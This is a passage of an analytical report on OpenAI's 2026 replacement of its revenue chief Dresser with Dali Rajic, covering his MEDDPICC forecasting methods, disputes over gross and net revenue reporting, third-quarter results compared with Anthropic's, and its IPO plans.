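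If Brockman was judging Dresser in early July, he could look at her second-quarter record. Enterprise revenue had grown by more than half since the start of April, but Anthropic had grown faster. That record might have disappointed a demanding manager, but few people would call it a failure.

### Predictable sales before an IPO

OpenAI may also have wanted someone who could make its revenue easier to forecast. Public companies usually tell investors what they expect to earn in the next quarter, and their share prices often fall when they miss. OpenAI's revenue is hard to predict because so much of it depends on how much customers use its products. Enterprise customers bring in about $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion annualized. If they used OpenAI's products 10 per cent less than its sales staff expected, the company would fall about $500 million short that quarter.

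OpenAI's description of Rajic supports this explanation. The company praised his experience of running "disciplined, metrics-led revenue organizations", and Brockman spoke of repeatable execution. One of Rajic's former colleagues told Forlini that predictable revenue was exactly what investors would look for before the IPO. The timing also makes sense, because a listing is likely in 2027 and a revenue chief who started in August would have some months to learn the business before investors examined it.

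However, the former colleague was describing the benefits of Rajic's methods and did not claim to know why OpenAI had replaced Dresser. Dresser had herself been trying to set up the kind of reporting that forecasts depend on. Replacing her was also risky, because a new revenue chief has to get to know the staff and customers before he can forecast what they will do, and some of her people might leave too, as Voss did a week later.

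The wish for predictable sales probably explains OpenAI's choice of Rajic better than it explains Dresser's departure. A company preparing for an IPO would have looked for much the same qualities in a replacement even if Dresser had resigned for her own reasons.

### Brockman's team and Dresser's own choice

When a Stratechery interviewer suggested that OpenAI seemed to veer from one reorganisation to the next, Brockman replied that sometimes the team "that's right for one phase is not the right team for the next phase". He said he had spent much of 2026 building a leadership team he was excited about. He did not mention Dresser in that answer, and his example was the decision to cancel Sora. Still, the answer closely resembles his statement of 13 August, which associated Dresser with a "formative period" and Rajic with what came after.

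The events of July and August also fit this explanation. Dresser's two earlier managers had left or were leaving, and her new manager had not chosen her. Within weeks of taking over, Brockman personally decided to hire Rajic. A source told Axios that Brockman was taking on a bigger role in OpenAI's next phase of growth, and Axios reported that he had been building his own team of leaders.

Brockman was also meeting more customers than ever before, according to a source quoted by Axios, who called him "a founder in founder mode". If a co-founder can meet the chief executives of big customers, the company has less need for a revenue chief who spends most of her time doing so, as Dresser did, and more need for one who stays behind to manage 1,200 people. This can only be part of the explanation, because OpenAI told Forlini that Rajic would travel frequently too.

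OpenAI's emphasis on discipline and metrics is the best evidence of what Brockman thought Rajic would do better than Dresser. His wish for his own team does not explain this, since he could have kept her, particularly after a month like July.

Dresser may simply have wanted to leave. She said the decision was hers, and she had reasons to make it. Her job had grown enormously within four months, she was working around the clock, and she was on her third manager. Having run Slack, she might also have wanted more independence than she could expect under a co-founder who was taking control of most of the company.

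Money is a less likely reason. Field suggested in The Verge that some executives were cashing out before the IPO, and Forlini thought Lightcap had probably profited from the recent sale of employee shares. But Dresser had been at OpenAI for eight months, compared with Lightcap's eight years, and would normally have had much less stock to sell. If OpenAI was about to become a trillion-dollar public company, she had a financial reason to stay.

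The main evidence against a purely personal decision is that OpenAI quickly had a successor ready and Dresser named no new job. Lightcap did not describe his next venture in detail, but he said he was starting one, and he announced his departure himself. OpenAI announced Dresser's departure under a headline about her replacement.

Dresser's decision to leave may have been closely connected to Brockman's plans. Executives often resign once they realise that a new manager wants somebody else, and both sides can then truthfully call it the executive's decision. Most likely, Brockman wanted to choose his own revenue chief, who would run sales in a more standardised way, and Dresser left when she realised this. The date of Kushner's introduction would help test this. If he introduced Rajic as a candidate for the job before Dresser had told anyone that she wanted to leave, Brockman was already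 looking to replace her.

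## Her successor and OpenAI's sales since August 2026

Dali Rajic took over as OpenAI's chief revenue officer on 24 August 2026. Like Dresser, he had long sold software to large companies. His former colleagues describe his approach to sales as stricter and more standardised. He soon began hiring people who had worked with him before.

### Rajic's career

In the early 2010s Rajic worked at BMC Software with John McMahon, whom one of Forlini's sources called "the godfather of enterprise sales". Jyoti Bansal hired Rajic in 2012 to lead sales at AppDynamics, which made software for finding faults in a company's applications. Rajic became chief revenue officer and helped pitch AppDynamics to investors before its planned IPO in 2017. Cisco bought the company for $3.7 billion the day before its shares were due to start trading, and the deal required Rajic to stay for two years.

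He moved to Zscaler, a cloud security company, in 2019. He ran sales and marketing there and, according to OpenAI, also served as president and chief operating officer. In 2024 he went to Wiz, which Google bought for $32 billion in 2026.

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, expected Rajic to play a key part in OpenAI's IPO. Rajic has never taken a company through an IPO. He prepared AppDynamics for one, but Cisco bought the company first, and Zscaler had listed the year before he joined. His five years at Zscaler may be more useful, since they gave him experience of selling for a public company, whose share price can fall after one bad quarter.

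Most of the praise for Rajic comes from friends and former colleagues. Bansal, who had hired him, told Forlini that "if OpenAI is behind on enterprise, he is definitely the guy". A source with ties to Anthropic, who had less reason to flatter him, called his recruitment a "coup" for OpenAI.

His background in security mattered because OpenAI wanted to sell much more security software. Its Daybreak programme offers businesses models that help prevent hacks and breaches, and OpenAI had added several tiers of access on 10 August, three days before it announced his appointment. Rajic had sold security software for closer to seven years than the decade that The Next Web's *OpenAI loses a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce* credits him with, since AppDynamics was not a security company. He will know many of the executives who buy such products. They often have to approve an AI agent before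 anyone else in the company may use it, so these contacts could also help him sell Codex and Frontier.

### The MEDDPICC checklist

Former colleagues told Forlini that Rajic treats sales as more of a science than an art. He follows MEDDPICC, a checklist for judging whether a large sale is likely to close. McMahon and two colleagues developed it in 1996 at PTC, a Boston software company. Several people who learned to sell there now run well-known technology companies or their sales teams.

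Suppose that OpenAI is trying to sell a freight company agents that handle claims for lost and damaged goods, for $12 million a year. The salesperson would have to find out eight things:

| Part | What it means | The freight company |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The benefit in numbers | Staff spend 40 minutes on each of 600,000 claims a year. Cutting this to 10 minutes would save 300,000 hours, worth $18 million at $60 an hour. |
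| Economic buyer | The person who can approve the money | The finance chief, whom the salesperson has never met |
| Decision criteria | What the product must do to be chosen | Pay the wrong amount in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and keep all data in the company's own cloud |
| Decision process | How the company will choose | A six-week trial, then a vote by four executives |
| Paper process | Legal, security and purchasing paperwork | Usually ten weeks |
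| Identify pain | The problem that makes the company act | Customers wait three weeks for their money, and two large ones have threatened to leave |
| Champion | An influential employee who argues for the purchase when the salesperson is not there | The head of claims, who has promised the board shorter waits |
| Competition | The alternatives, including doing nothing | Claude through Amazon, or more claims staff |

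On 1 September, the salesperson is 80 per cent sure the contract will start on 1 October. The contract is worth $3 million a quarter, so OpenAI's fourth-quarter forecast includes 80 per cent of that, or $2.4 million.

A manager who follows the checklist would remove the $2.4 million. The trial and paperwork will take 16 weeks, until 22 December, so the contract will bring in almost nothing before January. The salesperson also has not met the finance chief. If OpenAI has won only 40 per cent of past deals where that was the case, the forecast for the first quarter of 2027 should include $1.2 million.

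The manager can also see that the head of claims could next arrange a meeting with the finance chief, and that the lawyers could start during the trial, which would cut the wait from 16 weeks to ten.

The forecast for a single deal is always wrong, because the customer either signs or does not, so the method is more useful for many deals at once. Suppose OpenAI has 40 deals of this size, and its salespeople give each a 70 per cent chance of starting next quarter. They would forecast revenue of $84 million. The checklist might show that 15 deals are complete, 15 have one or two gaps and ten have many. If such deals start on time in 80, 40 and 10 per cent of cases respectively, OpenAI can expect 19 contracts and $57 million. If the finance chief had promised investors the salespeople's figure, revenue would fall short by almost a third.

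This is harder at OpenAI than at an older software company. The percentages have to come from records of past deals, which seem to have been poor when Dresser arrived, and they go out of date quickly when a competitor's new model can change what customers want within weeks. MEDDPICC also mainly predicts whether a customer will sign, while much of OpenAI's revenue depends on how much the customer uses the product afterwards. The metrics can help with this, because the customer success staff can later check whether the freight company is saving 30 minutes per claim.

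### How early activity measures work

Rajic also uses what salespeople call leading indicators to predict, within a few months, which new recruits will succeed. Forlini's examples are how many first meetings a salesperson has set up and how many product demonstrations they have given customers.

A manager who waited for signed contracts would need much longer. Suppose one in four first meetings leads to a demonstration and one in five demonstrations leads to a contract. Each contract then takes 20 first meetings, so a salesperson with a target of four contracts a year needs 80, or about 20 every three months. Someone who has held only six after three months is on course for about one contract that year. The manager can see this long before the first contract is due, and can help the salesperson or find a replacement.

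Rajic reportedly prefers the second option. A former colleague told Forlini that when salespeople fall short, "you don't hesitate, you move them out of the business," and described the aim as a highly predictable sales "machine".

One weakness of counting first meetings is that salespeople can fill their calendars with meetings that lead nowhere. The count is also a poor measure for staff who look after existing customers, who supplied most of OpenAI's growth in July. A salesperson who spends six months persuading one bank to expand its contract may be worth more to OpenAI than one who holds 80 first meetings.

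### Comparison with Dresser

Rajic and Dresser probably differ less than their former colleagues' recollections suggest. Colleagues remember Rajic for measuring salespeople and Dresser for visiting customers, but Dresser also tried to introduce detailed reporting, and Rajic's friends expected him to travel a lot to see clients. After 14 years at Salesforce, which sells CRM software, Dresser was probably also familiar with structured forecasting.

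There is also little evidence for the contrast. Forlini's description of Dresser's methods comes from a former employee and an unidentified source. Her description of Rajic's methods comes from people who had worked with him at earlier companies, two of whom did not want to be named. She published it on the day he started at OpenAI, so it doesn't cover how he has run sales there.

Two days later Garfinkle, a colleague of Forlini's at Fortune, wrote of Dresser that Forlini's sources "suggest OpenAI decided to let her go" and to take the job in a different direction. This contradicts Dresser's account that she decided to leave. It is the most direct report that OpenAI dismissed her, but it is second-hand and from unnamed sources, and Forlini did not include it in her profile of Rajic.

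### Rebuilding the sales organisation

When OpenAI announced Rajic's appointment, it also announced a partnership with the recruiters Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help it build a "world-class go-to-market team". It did not publish the terms or say how many people it wanted to hire.

The sales organisation lost another leader before Rajic arrived. The Information reported on 21 August, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Kaylin Voss, vice-president of sales for the Americas, had resigned after five months. She had been Slack's chief revenue officer and was returning to Salesforce. Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, welcomed her "home" on X.

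Voss gave no public reason, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not named a successor or said whether it would keep her way of dividing customers by industry. Forlini saw Voss's resignation as a consequence of Dresser's exit, which is plausible, since Voss had worked with Dresser at Salesforce and left a week after the announcement. She can't have resigned over how Rajic managed her, because he started the following Monday. Dresser does not appear to have announced a new job since leaving.

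Rajic made his first major hire in September. As Forlini reported in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (2026), Brian McCarthy took a new post as head of worldwide sales, to enlarge the sales team and grow the enterprise business, including overseas. He had worked for Rajic at AppDynamics and had run sales at the coding company Cursor, joining SpaceX when it bought Cursor in August. His time at Cursor should be useful, because coding agents were OpenAI's most important product for businesses.

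According to a source familiar with the hires, Rajic also recruited Mark Fleming, who ran enterprise sales at the data company Snowflake, and Jaime Patel, who led the engineers supporting Snowflake's sales staff in North America.

OpenAI also hired at least five executives from Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses to work with the outside firms that sell and install its products, according to *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026). It made these hires over several months, so it may have recruited some of them under Dresser. They continue her plan of selling through Amazon and the consultancies. Forlini and Haranas describe new people and posts but no job cuts, although Rajic's reputation suggests that cuts may follow.

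### The $70 billion figure

At the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion and its business revenue had more than doubled since July, according to sources cited in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026).

Nine days later, Mills wrote in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the run rate was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. OpenAI had counted its partner sales gross in the earlier figure, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

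In April, Dresser had accused Anthropic of using this method to make its revenue look bigger. Less than seven weeks after announcing her exit, OpenAI was using it to present its own revenue to investors. OpenAI had a good reason, since a gross figure is the right one to compare with Anthropic's. But the figure became public without an explanation, so anyone who compared it with the $40 billion reported for July would have thought the run rate had risen by 75 per cent in two months, when it had risen by 25 per cent.

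Dresser was right that the reporting method matters, but by September gross reporting added far more to OpenAI's revenue than to Anthropic's. It increased OpenAI's run rate by 40 per cent, from $50 billion to $70 billion. Net reporting would lower Anthropic's run rate by only about 8 per cent, because its partners keep much less of each sale than OpenAI's do.

Reuters and Axios disagree about which partner sales OpenAI normally counts as revenue. According to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report published by KSL, OpenAI does not count sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. Mills wrote in Axios that OpenAI counts its own share of certain partner sales. Mills' version fits better with how OpenAI treated its Azure sales in the past.

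### Third-quarter results

OpenAI told investors on 10 November that its actual revenue from July to September was $10 billion. At that pace, revenue would be $40 billion a year, about what one would expect if the run rate rose from $33 billion in June to $50 billion in September. This supports the lower of the two September figures.

| 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Change from previous quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Change from previous quarter |
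|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | +18% | $11.5 billion | +144% |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | almost +50% | $17.0 billion | +47% |

OpenAI was thus growing as fast as Anthropic, after growing far more slowly in the spring. But Anthropic started with higher revenue, so its lead widened from $4.8 billion to $7 billion. Anthropic would still have led if both companies had used the same accounting method. If both had reported net revenue, Anthropic would have had about $15.6 billion. If both had reported gross revenue, and partner sales had added 40 per cent to OpenAI's revenue throughout the quarter, OpenAI would have had about $14 billion.

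OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Dina wrote in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), citing documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. Because revenue grew faster, the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. Including that pay, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million.

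People familiar with the results mostly credited OpenAI's products for the revenue growth. A source for The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* pointed to demand for newer models and enterprise products. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), also cited "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. None of the sources mentioned the change of revenue chief, and Rajic had been there for only the last five weeks of the quarter.

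### The flat autumn

OpenAI's run rate then stopped growing and was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources and relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. This was about 20 per cent less than OpenAI had expected, which implies an internal target of roughly $62 billion.

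| 2026 | Annualized revenue (net) | Chief revenue officer |
|---|---|---|
| June | about $33 billion | Dresser |
| July | about $40 billion | Dresser |
| September | about $50 billion | Rajic, from 24 August |
| November | about $50 billion | Rajic |

The Journal's sources at least partly blame GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it for coding over Anthropic's Opus 5.5, though its ability to operate a computer impressed him. But OpenAI did not release GPT-6.2 until November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

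Customers had also stopped raising their spending, according to insiders cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The price cuts may partly explain this. If OpenAI lowers its prices by 20 per cent and customers use 25 per cent more, its revenue stays the same. It is unclear whether this happened, because OpenAI has not published the autumn usage figures needed to tell.

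OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It pointed to advertising and its Daybreak security products, and said its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. In the part of the reply that Forlini published, OpenAI did not dispute the November figure. The doubling happened before revenue levelled off.

### Anthropic's position among businesses

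If enterprise revenue was running at about $15 billion a year in June, doubling would have taken it to about $30 billion by the end of September, or 60 per cent of OpenAI's total. This is consistent with Brockman's statement at a conference on 4 November that enterprise made up more than half of revenue, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. He also admitted that the first half of the year had been difficult.

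Anthropic was still well ahead. Its run rate had passed $65 billion in July. If enterprises accounted for four fifths of that, the share Amodei gave in January, Anthropic's enterprise revenue was running at about $52 billion a year two months before OpenAI's reached $30 billion. Reporting revenue net would lower that figure only to about $48 billion.

The latest direct comparison of business spending is more favourable to OpenAI. In mid-September, Ramp's data showed businesses spending more on OpenAI's Astra model than on Anthropic's Fable. But this compares only one model from each company, and Anthropic also sells cheaper models, including the Opus line that the tester preferred to GPT-6.2. OpenAI could therefore lead in this comparison and still earn less from businesses overall. In July, OpenAI's best model had already earned more than Fable, but the businesses in Ramp's token data still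 spent more on Anthropic's models overall.

By December both companies also had more competition. Forlini reported that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share and that customers liked Amazon's first open model, Ergo. Amazon therefore competes with OpenAI while selling OpenAI's models through Bedrock.

### IPO timing

OpenAI still plans to go public in 2027. Brockman said at the November conference that the company expected to be ready that year, but he did not promise a date (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

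Anthropic went public before OpenAI, raising $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Landymore calls it the biggest IPO ever. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45 per cent above their initial price. Investors in OpenAI's IPO will therefore be able to compare OpenAI's quarterly results with Anthropic's.

Flat sales this autumn have already made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. In November it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was 25 times its run rate, up from 21 times in August. Investors would pay that only if they expected fast growth. By early December OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round even though it had lowered both the valuation and the amount, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites.

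OpenAI has enough cash, however, to wait for better sales figures before it goes public. It expected to use up $45 billion in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion, which would last nearly three years at that rate.

### Why it is too early to judge Rajic

OpenAI's revenue grew quickly under Dresser in July and was flat under Rajic in October and November, but this does not mean that Dresser was better at the job. Her team will have worked on some of the contracts that brought in money during the autumn, and deals that Rajic's team began in September may not be signed until 2027. Models and prices also changed in those months, and either can affect revenue faster than a new sales method.

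New staff take even longer to affect sales. If Rajic hired a salesperson in October who needed three months to learn the products, and a large contract took six months from first meeting to signature, the new hire would sign their first large contract in July 2027, possibly after the IPO.

The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts would be a fairer early test, because Rajic's former colleagues say he is good at making revenue predictable. Missing the November target by 20 per cent is a poor result by that standard. But OpenAI may have set the target before he arrived or in his first weeks, using records he had no time to improve. His own forecasts in 2027 will be better evidence, if he stays long enough. Neither Kramer nor Dresser held the job for a full year, and one of Forlini's sources wondered whether Rajic would still be there in 12 or 18 months.
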